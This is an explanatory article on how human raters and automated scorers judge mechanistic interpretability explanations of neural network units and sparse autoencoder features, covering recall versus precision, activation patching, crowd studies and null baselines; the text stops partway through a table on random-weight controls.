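# What Human Raters Check When They Judge a Mechanistic Explanation

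## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what could a person check about it?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, try to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output by studying the parts inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings, which an automatic training process adjusts. Its developers choose the training procedure and the data, but they do not write the rules the network follows. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks.

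A mechanistic explanation is a claim about what an internal part of a network does and how it contributes to the network's behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take the idea of a mechanism from the philosophy of science, where it means a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. By that standard, an explanation of the heart has to show how its chambers and valves pump blood, not just state that the heart pumps blood.

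### The parts and their descriptions

The smallest part that researchers usually describe is the neuron, a unit that takes in numbers from other units and puts out one number. That number is the neuron's activation, and a high activation means the neuron responds strongly to the current input. If a neuron had high activations on the word "blue" and almost none elsewhere, "blue" would be a natural label for it. Most neurons are less specific, and many respond to several things with no evident connection, which researchers call polysemanticity. No short label fits these neurons.

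For that reason, much recent work describes features instead. The activations at one point in a network form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers treat as standing for one concept, and its activation is how far the current position lies along it. A label is a claim that links the direction to something outside the network, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues point out that the word "feature" causes some confusion because researchers use it for both the direction and the thing outside the network.

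Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. The SAE converts each list of activations *h* into a longer list of feature activations *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* of the original list. In the standard version, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

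$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the feature activations, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts, so a solution with few active features scores better. Neither term measures what a feature means. The SAE produces numbered directions, and the labels are added afterwards. Sometimes a person writes them, but more often another language model reads the texts on which a feature was most active and proposes a phrase. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples.

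A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one task. Its explanation is longer and gives a role for each part. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, after the text A B C A B, it predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe two of its parts. Both are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The "previous-token head" copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. The "induction head" matches the second B with the position that carries this trace and makes C the likely next word.

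### Six checks on one label

In an invented example, a company has built a medical assistant on a language model, and an SAE trained on that model has a feature labeled "medicine doses". Someone deciding whether to believe the label could ask six questions about it.

| Question about the label | What a person needs in order to answer |
|---|---|
| Does it fit the examples shown? | The few texts on which the feature was most active |
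| Does it fit all inputs? | A broad sample of texts, including some with weak activation or none |
| Does changing the feature change the output? | Access to the model's internals, to alter the feature and run the model again |
| Does the claim hold on new data? | Texts unlike those that served to find and label the feature |
| Can someone else reproduce the result? | The code, the data and the time to repeat the work |
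| Does it help a decision? | A real choice, and a record of how people choose without the label |

Suppose the examples are ten excerpts such as "take 200 mg twice daily", "5 ml after meals" and "no more than 4 g in 24 hours". The label fits all ten, and a rater could confirm that in under a minute.

The label does worse on a broader sample. The feature is also active, though less strongly, on "250 g flour" and "a 10 mm bolt", and it stays at zero on "two tablets at bedtime". The label therefore misses many inputs that activate the feature and fits some that do not. Researchers measure these errors as recall and precision. A better description would be "a number with an abbreviated unit". Real labels often do badly when tested on broader samples. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then had a model predict each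 neuron's activations from its label. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more out of 1, although the score depends on the predicting model's skill as well as on the label.

All of this concerns what switches the feature on. A mechanistic explanation also has to cover what the feature does once it is on, and a person must intervene on the model to find that out. The usual tool is activation patching, also known as causal tracing or interchange intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as replacing some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes.

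Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt once more, but at one layer and one position in the text puts in the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to swing the answer in this context. If the answer is still "Rome", the relevant information sits elsewhere. The size of the effect is a subtraction:

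$$\text{effect}=M(\text{normal run})-M(\text{patched run})$$

Here *M* is a score computed from the output, such as how strongly the model prefers "Rome" to "Paris". Patching can mislead in its own ways, but it gives evidence about causes that a list of excerpts cannot.

To test the dose label, the experimenter could take the feature's activation from a text without any quantities and patch it into a question about paracetamol. If the recommended dose stays the same and only "mg" becomes "milligrams", the feature affects how the model writes units and has little to do with medicine. Real features show a milder form of this mismatch. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability* compared labels based on the texts that most activate a feature with labels based on the feature's effect on output.

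The labels from activating texts usually fitted the inputs better, but *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found them generally worse at capturing how a feature affects the text the model writes next.

A label that has passed earlier tests can still fail on new data. The feature might not activate on prescriptions in Spanish, or its effect might vanish when someone rewords the question. Barez and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether an intervention has the same effect across paraphrases. The feature may also fail to reproduce when a second team trains a new SAE from a different random starting point. These checks take time. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), human judges who reran interpretability studies spent an average of 2.2 hours per task.

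The company wants to use the feature as an alarm, so that a pharmacist reviews every answer on which it is active. An alarm that goes off for flour but not for "two tablets at bedtime" is a poor one, and a plain search for drug names might do better. Barez and colleagues suggest a more general measure of usefulness, which is how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation minus how often they do so without it. An accurate label can still score zero if it adds nothing to what people already knew.

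### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The label "medicine doses" is plausible because it is a familiar idea and ten excerpts support it, but it is unfaithful because the feature responds to many kinds of quantities and affects only the spelling of units. "A number with an abbreviated unit" is close to faithful, but a rater who sees the same ten excerpts might well rate it lower because every excerpt is plainly about medicine.

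Looking wrong is therefore also poor evidence that an explanation is wrong. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects warnings that a strange explanation may mean either that the explanation method has failed or that the method works and the model is doing something strange. A person cannot tell which by looking at the explanation, and a safety reviewer would badly want to know if the model were doing something strange.

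Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgements of an explanation's quality. They argue that anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already understand the model, and so can only report whether the explanation is convincing. They argue that usefulness shouldn't be used to test faithfulness either, and give the example of an imaginary system that highlights words in its input as the reasons for its answers. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights more, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

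This is a strong argument against raters who only read. It is weaker against someone who patches a feature and watches the output, because that person judges the result of an experiment and doesn't need to understand the model beforehand. Even so, nobody observes faithfulness directly. Researchers assess it with proxy measures that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves want faithfulness graded on a scale, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

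### Other kinds of explanation

Mechanistic work is part of explainable AI (XAI), but much of that field doesn't examine a model's internal parts. Saliency maps highlight the pixels or words that most influenced an answer. Methods such as SHAP and LIME give each input a weight, for instance how much an applicant's income contributed to a loan refusal. XAI researchers call these inputs "features" too. Barez and colleagues observe that such methods show which inputs matter, but not the computation that links them to the output.

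A language model can also write out reasons for its own answer, but those reasons are themselves output and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that language models' explanations of themselves favoured plausibility at the expense of faithfulness, and attributed this to how developers train the models.

Most of what researchers know about how people react to explanations comes from this wider family. Lincroft and colleagues describe the evidence as substantial but mixed, and say it has not addressed whether non-experts can engage productively with mechanistic explanations. In their own experiment with 61 non-experts, they could not detect a difference in learning between their patching tool and a rival teaching tool.

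The older findings should be applied to mechanistic explanations with care, for two reasons. First, a saliency map explains one prediction, while a feature label is a claim about one part of a model across every input. Second, the readers differ, because mechanistic work, as Williams and colleagues define it, mainly serves researchers and developers. If loan officers trust highlighted inputs too much, we can't infer from this how often interpretability researchers trust bad labels. Findings that depend mostly on the reader should carry over better. One candidate is a concern that Nauta and colleagues report from several critics, that people favour simple explanations close to what they already expected.

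### How often researchers ask people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest estimate of how often XAI researchers test their explanations on people. The team spent three months working with a professional librarian to refine searches of Scopus, a large database of scholarly papers. One search found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained "XAI", or words such as "explainable" and "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253 papers, set 16 aside as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the rest, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

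That figure is a lower bound, because Suh and colleagues did not review the 18,001 papers that the narrower search removed. That search could have missed many relevant papers, since its terms included "test", "trial" and "interview" but neither "study" nor "participants". It would have excluded a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants". The total of 18,254 also includes papers that do not claim to help human readers. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The figure is even weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability, because a paper about circuits in language models need not contain any of the search terms.

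Surveys that examined the contents of papers found higher shares. Nauta and colleagues found that, of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, one in five evaluated it with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that look right. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 more recent papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found that about 11% claimed a user study and 56% claimed a test of faithfulness. At two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language, the share with a user study was between 19% and 20%. A language model classified the papers by answering 20 set questions about each one. The team checked only 25 of its answers, drawn at random, and agreed with 88% of them. At conferences of this kind, the share of papers with a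 user study seems to be between a tenth and a fifth.

Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for claims of explainability. Their position is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's, although the two seem to contradict each other. Human testing is the only way to show whether people understand an explanation, but showing whether the explanation is true requires experiments on the model.

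The questions in the human studies are more worrying than the number of studies. Suh and colleagues found that in many of the 128, researchers asked participants little more than whether a method seemed explainable, yes or no, or had them compare it with a plainly worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. Such questions measure plausibility. Thirteen studies also did not report how many people took part.

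Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, and 44% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Fifteen percent said they had not checked whether the explanations were correct but assumed they were because they matched their expectations. Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic methods, so the results mostly describe users of other explanation methods.

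## What do raters look at when they judge a label for a neuron or feature?

Raters mostly look at inputs that made the unit respond strongly and say whether the label fits them. Feldhus and Kopf describe this as the most common use of human judges for labels, and researchers working on image networks were already doing it in 2015. This check can reveal only one of the two main ways a label goes wrong.

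### The usual crowd study

A typical study of an image network runs as follows.

1. The researchers put a large set of images, say 50,000, through the network and record one neuron's activation on each.
2. They keep the images with the highest activations and set the rest aside.
3. A labelling method, often another AI model, proposes a label such as "pets".
4. Paid workers on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk see the selected images next to the label and say whether it describes them.
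5. The label's score is the share of the selected images that at least half of the workers think it fits.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, wrote this procedure down as a formula. Let *a* be the list of the neuron's activations on every image in the set, and *c* the list of the shares of workers who see the labelled concept in each image. A function *B* turns both lists into ones and zeros. In *B(a)* a one marks an image in the top group, and in *B(c)* a one marks an image that at least half of the workers think the label fits. The score is then

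$$s=\frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\lVert B(a)\rVert_1}$$

The numerator counts the images in the top group that fit the label, and the denominator counts all the images in the top group. An image outside that group has a zero in *B(a)*, so it adds nothing to either count. The researchers therefore don't pay workers to judge those images.

This is the formula for recall. If we treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron activates, the numerator is the number of true positives and the denominator is the number of true positives plus false negatives. The formula leaves out false positives, which are images that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. Precision has the same numerator but divides by the number of images in the whole set that fit the label, so someone has to look at images that didn't activate the neuron to calculate it.

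Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron activates on the first three. The table shows scores for four labels for this neuron. The last column is intersection over union (IoU), the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Label | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
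|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Workers in the usual study would see only two dogs and a cat. All three are animals, so "animal" gets full marks and ties with the right answer, "pet". Precision has the opposite weakness, because it also gives full marks to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Of the three scores, only IoU ranks "pet" above every other label.

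Recall is still useful because the usual study will identify a bad label that fits only a few of the inputs that activate a neuron most. High recall is much weaker evidence that a label is good, since any label that is broad enough, such as "photograph", will score well.

### Two tests for the score itself

Labels that are too broad are common outside toy examples. A neuron labeled "birds" might respond only to birds in flight. Or the top images might all share a property, such as a blue background, that mostly doesn't activate the neuron in other images. When a label is too narrow, it's usually because the neuron is polysemantic and the label names only one of the things that activate it.

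Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into tests for any scoring method. For each neuron, they start with a list of the inputs that fit its correct label. In the missing-labels test, they delete each entry with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. The altered list should score lower than the correct one, so they count the share of neurons for which the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran one version of each test on real units from vision and language models and another on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A scoring method passes if the share exceeds 90% in every version of both tests.

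They tested 18 scoring methods, and five passed: F1-score (a kind of average of precision and recall), IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over all activation thresholds). The results on real units for those five and some of the methods that failed were as follows.

| Scoring method | Units whose score fell, labels missing | Units whose score fell, extra labels | Passed |
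|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |

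Recall did not fall for any unit when the label became twice as broad, because the recall formula counts only the top group and extra labels can't lower that count.

Most of the other failures occur because the unit is rarely active. If a unit is active on one input in 2,000 and its label fits twice as many inputs as it should, the label is wrong about one input in 2,000, so its accuracy is still 99.95%. SAE features are especially prone to this because training pushes them to be active rarely.

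The two rows for correlation differ only in which inputs the researchers sampled. Bills and colleagues scored their GPT-2 XL labels on a mixture of top inputs and random ones, but a small random sample seldom contains the inputs that would show a label is too broad. If a label wrongly fits 1% of all inputs, a random sample of 25 has only about a 22% chance of including any of those inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why another team had found that some of the GPT-2 XL labels had very high correlation scores but rather low F1-scores.

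They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. As a separate check, they took units whose function they already knew, such as the neurons in a classifier's final layer, and measured how reliably each scoring method ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, and recall scored 0.67. All of these methods test only which inputs activate a unit, not how the unit affects the output.

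### A crowd study that covers all inputs

If correlation over all inputs is the right score, a crowd study also needs ratings for images that don't activate the neuron, which is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid $0.004 for each judgement of one image. At that rate, having three raters judge all 50,000 images in a standard test set would cost about $600 per label, or about $600,000 for the 1,000 labels they wanted to score.

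Rating a small random sample instead runs into the rarity problem again, because most samples would contain no image that fits the label. The team used importance sampling, which means choosing some images more often than others and correcting for it afterwards. Correlation is an average over images of a product, *ā* times *c̄*, where *ā* is the neuron's activation and *c̄* is the concept's presence, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The images that matter most to the average are those where the product is large. The researchers don't know *c̄* before the raters have done their work, so they use a rough guess from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. They then choose image *i* with a probability *q* that grows with the size of the guessed product, and estimate the correlation from the chosen set *S* as

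$$\rho_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

Here *p* is the image's probability of being picked under uniform sampling. An image that was twenty times as likely to be picked counts for one twentieth as much, so the guess affects the estimate's precision but should not bias it. The method needed about one thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach the same error.

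The other difficulty was that raters made mistakes. To measure how often, the team took five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard" and had nine raters label each of 300 images. The raters disagreed with the known answer 13% of the time.

When a concept is rare, a 13% error rate means that most of the images a rater marks as containing it do not. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard. A rater who is wrong 13% of the time marks about 9 of those 10, but also about 129 of the 990 images without a lizard. Only about 6% of the marked images therefore contain one. A majority vote among three raters still leaves about 46 images wrongly marked, compared with 9 or 10 correctly marked.

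The team therefore pooled the ratings with Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be there. If *m* raters look at an image and *k* of them say yes, each rater errs with probability *η*, and the prior is *π*, the probability that the concept is present is

$$\frac{(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{m-k}\,\pi}{(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{m-k}\,\pi+\eta^{k}\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}\,(1-\pi)}$$

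With an error rate of 13% and a prior of 1%, one yes raises the probability that an image shows a lizard to 6%. Two raters who both say yes raise it to 31%, and three raise it to 75%. With a prior of 50% from SigLIP, two yeses would raise it to 98%. The formula assumes that raters err independently and at the same rate on every image. This is doubtful for confusing images, because several raters are likely to make the same mistake.

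Pooling with SigLIP's estimates as the prior cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. In the main study, two raters judged 90 images for each label, which cost $0.72 per label and $720 in total. The team estimates that reaching the same accuracy without the two savings would have cost $108,000, or 150 times as much. Rating every image for every label would have cost around $600,000.

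The task also changed. Raters saw 15 images and were asked to select those that contained, for example, a ground beetle, and to look the term up if it was unfamiliar. Nothing on the page showed how strongly the neuron had responded to any image. Raters were now labelling pictures rather than judging an explanation, and the researchers compared their selections with the neuron's responses afterwards. This seems to me the study's best idea, because a rater who doesn't know how the neuron responded can't be swayed by a plausible explanation of it. However, the researchers estimated that raters would spend only 15 seconds per page, or one second per image. The raters were workers in the United States with over 10,000 approved tasks each.

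The study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks. Linear Explanations, which chooses the concept that best predicts a neuron's activation over its whole range, had the highest average correlation, at 0.19. CLIP-Dissect, which also matches neurons to a list of concepts, came second with 0.16. The other three scored about 0.12. Two of them, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, are newer methods in which language models write the labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two methods focus on the highest activations and so produce labels too specific to cover the weaker ones. They also found that the quality of these labels varied more from neuron to neuron.

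The ranking warrants caution because the winning method used SigLIP to find its labels, and the study also used SigLIP's estimates to pool the ratings. When the researchers pooled with a uniform prior instead, the winner's lead over the runner-up shrank to 0.02 or 0.03 in each network, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02.

The low scores matter more than the ranking of the methods. The best of the five methods had an average correlation of only 0.19, which is weak even allowing for noisy ratings. Many of these labels would probably have looked fine next to the top images.

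### What researchers see when they rate SAE features

Crowd workers have mostly judged neurons in image networks. The raters of SAE features in language models have usually been interpretability researchers, often the people who built the SAE. These raters look at a page of information about a feature, try to think of an explanation, and report whether there is a good one, rather than checking a given label as the crowd workers do.

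Researchers at Anthropic set the pattern in 2023 with a very small language model. A neuron can seem to have a single meaning when raters see only the examples that activate it most, so the researchers divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One of the team, who did not know which units were SAE features and which were neurons, wrote an interpretation of each unit and then scored it on a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. The rubric allowed up to three points for the rater's confidence in the interpretation and up to five for its fit with the activating words. It allowed up to three for the interpretation's fit with the words that the unit makes more likely to come next, with an extra point available if the words that didn't fit had clearly smaller effects, and up to three for how specific the interpretation was.

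One annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. One person's taste can hardly account for such a large gap. But the rubric also gives points for the rater's confidence, which is close to a measure of plausibility, and nobody else scored the same units. The interpretations also fitted strongly activating intervals better than weak ones, so showing only the top examples would have made the features look better than they were.

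In 2024 the question raters usually answered became simpler. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced a type of SAE called JumpReLU and tested whether its features were as easy to interpret as those of two existing types. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B, in random order, for a total of 405 ratings. For each feature, they saw summary information and activating examples from the whole range of activation strengths. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it had one meaning, and added a short explanation where there was one.

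All three types of SAE received similar ratings. This favors the new type, which rebuilt the model's activations more accurately than one of its rivals and at least as accurately as the other. The ratings are weaker evidence about any single feature, because raters saw only activating examples. They could notice an explanation that was too narrow but had little chance of noticing one that was too broad. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not report how often raters agreed, and they say it is unclear how well such ratings track what makes an SAE useful.

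The same group had run a similar study earlier that year for Gated SAEs, one of the two types in the later comparison. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model and seven judged 192 from another. They judged whether each feature's behaviour had an explanation, particularly on its highest-activating examples. They did not know which SAE a feature came from, although a software problem let them tell when they were rating certain features from the attention layers. With "No" counted as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, Gated SAEs scored 0.13 points higher than standard ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded that the two types were at least comparable. Each feature had only one rater, so the study could not measure agreement between raters.

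In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), two of the researchers reviewed 30 random features per sparse autoencoder together. For each feature, a page showed the 20 texts with the highest activation, random texts with weaker activation, the words the feature promotes, and the earlier words and attention heads that contributed to it. The two raters accepted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top texts and throughout the weaker ones.

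Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the two raters accepted between 60% and 97% of the features in each layer, and 80% on average. For one layer of the larger model Gemma-2B, they accepted 66%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 83%. The interval is wide because they rated only 30 features, and it does not account for their mistakes. Because they rated jointly, we can't tell how often they would have disagreed. Kissane and colleagues expect that the raters accepted some features that have several meanings and rejected others whose meaning was too abstract to spot.

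For a few features, the researchers went much further, which showed how much a page of examples leaves out. One feature seemed to detect that "board" should come next because of an earlier repetition. For example, it activates when "black" appears again in a text that already contains "blackboard". The researchers wrote a simple program to flag every occurrence of this pattern and compared its output with the feature's activations. Strong activations nearly always matched the pattern, but weak ones often did not.

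They then searched a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for places where the pattern occurred but the feature did not activate, and read all 68 that they found. In these places "board" was clearly the wrong continuation, often because the text contained a stronger repetition of something else.

They also tested a rival explanation, that the feature just activates whenever the model expects "board". They wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard and stopped it after "chalk", where the model is confident that "board" comes next. The feature did not activate, but it did when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the same sentence. With these steps they checked precision, recall and the rival explanation, none of which they could have checked by looking at 20 top examples. The process is slow, and they did not attempt it for the hundreds of features behind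 their percentages.

### Human ratings in 2026

Some recent studies have people use a label instead of asking them whether it seems right. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each received labels for 50 features. Each label came with two texts on similar subjects, and the annotator had to pick the one that activated the feature. With labels from the best method, annotators were right 43.67 times out of 50 on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The older studies did not include a similar text that fails to activate the feature. Including one helps reveal when a label is too broad, because such a label will tend to fit both texts.

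In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read a feature's label and a passage, then rated on a four-point scale whether the passage would activate the feature. The features came from a system that retrieves medical texts. The experts' averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages. The other three passages activated the feature when the experts expected them not to, so the labels had missed something.

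That is a good result under favourable conditions. The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so they aren't typical. Half of the passages activated the feature, a far higher share than in practice. The experts made no false positives among the other 15 passages, but with so few passages the true rate could be as high as 18%. For a feature that is active on one text in a thousand, false positives at that rate would outnumber the real cases by well over a hundred to one, for the same reason as with the lizards.

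Researchers have also begun to measure agreement, though often between a person and a machine. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated interpretations of 40 features on a five-point scale, without seeing each other's ratings or the system's scores. The interpretations covered both what activates a feature and what it does to the output. A rating of 4 or more counted as plausible. One researcher agreed with the system about plausibility on 38 features and the other on 37, so the two disagreed with each other on at most five. The paper rightly presents this as evidence about human judgements of plausibility, since two experts who see the same evidence can agree and both be wrong.

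In other work, a language model rates the features and people only check the model's ratings. *C²R* (2026) had three annotators each make 450 predictions about 30 features, to confirm that GPT-5-mini could stand in for them. The model's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the scores based on its answers correlated less closely with the scores based on theirs, at 0.74. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o read each feature's top-activating texts, describe the feature and score it, and uses human annotators to check the model. GPT-4o sees the same kind of texts that earlier human raters saw, so a description that is too broad can score as well as it did with them.

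The tool in *DECODE* (2026) uses human time more selectively. Three people with interpretability research experience used it to diagnose problems in the automatic labelling of 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. They inspected by hand only the features the tool showed them, and the tool then extended their judgements to the rest. The paper presents this as a set of case studies, so it is hard to estimate from them how often such judgements are right.

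Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, assess SAE features from vision models without asking people to rate them. They compare the features with concepts that people have already marked in a collection of images. They then test the matches on pairs of artificial images that differ in exactly one attribute, to see whether the matching feature responds to the change. The method can only recognise concepts that someone thought to annotate, so a feature that stands for something unexpected would look meaningless, even though it might be the one that a safety reviewer most wanted to find.

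## Do meaningless explanations score as well as real ones?

They often do when a language model gives the score. Very few studies have put the question to human raters.

A null baseline is the score a method gets when there is nothing real to explain. Researchers measure it by running the whole procedure on material where a good result would mean nothing, such as a network with random weights. If that material scores as well as the real material, a high score is not evidence that the method has explained anything.

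Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this number. Kissane and colleagues' two raters accepted 80% of the features they saw in GPT-2 Small. Suppose that raters accept every genuine feature, and also accept a share *p₀* of features that mean nothing. If they accept a share *p* overall, the share of genuine features is

$$g=\frac{p-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If *p* is 80% and *p₀* is 5%, about 79% of the features are genuine. If *p₀* is 60% instead, only half are, and if *p₀* is 80%, the ratings give no reason to think that any are.

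### Two early warnings

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroys a network's ability to classify, so a map of the pixels behind its answer should change a great deal. Some methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the answer. Other methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced maps that barely changed and mostly traced edges, much as a simple edge detector would.

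A rater who saw such a map of a bird photo, with the beak and wing outlined, would have concluded that the network recognised the bird by its beak and wing, even if the map came from a network that couldn't recognise anything.

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a different way to misread a neuron in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked for a pattern, then repeated this with other collections of text. The same neuron could show one clear pattern in one collection and an unrelated pattern in another. They attributed this partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A rater who saw sentences from one collection would have given the neuron a single, simple meaning, and a second rater with the same collection would probably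 have agreed. Checking a second collection exposed the mistake. Comparing BERT with a network with random weights would not have, because BERT was trained and the pattern was really there.

### How a language model scores a label

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to rate, so researchers usually have a language model do it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original method, simulation. The scoring model sees only the label and some texts, and predicts how strongly the unit will activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

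A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means they are no help. This method has a real advantage over asking raters whether a label seems right, because a prediction can be shown to be wrong. But labels with high scores can still produce many errors. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels GPT-4 had scored highest. The labels had a precision of 0.64, so more than a third of the activations they predicted did not occur.

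Simulation is also expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) proposed cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. In "detection", the scoring model is given a label and predicts which of several texts activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it is given texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens activate the feature. They estimate that fuzzing costs $676 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B, against $18,700 for token-by-token simulation.

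Paulo and colleagues also checked these scores against people. Human raters read 81 labels alongside about 700 texts and chose one of four grades, ranging from "not related to the text" to a top grade for labels that describe the activation. The rank correlation with the human grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the labels that score well automatically are largely the ones people grade highly. If meaningless labels also score well automatically, that is a reason to suspect the human ratings too, but not proof that they are flawed.

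### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied Adebayo's check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token in the network.

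| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model as it was |
| Step 0 | Took the weights from before any training |
| Re-randomised | Drew every weight at random, with the same mean and variance as in the trained model |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Did the same, but kept the trained embeddings |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but fed in fresh random noise for each token, even when a token recurred |

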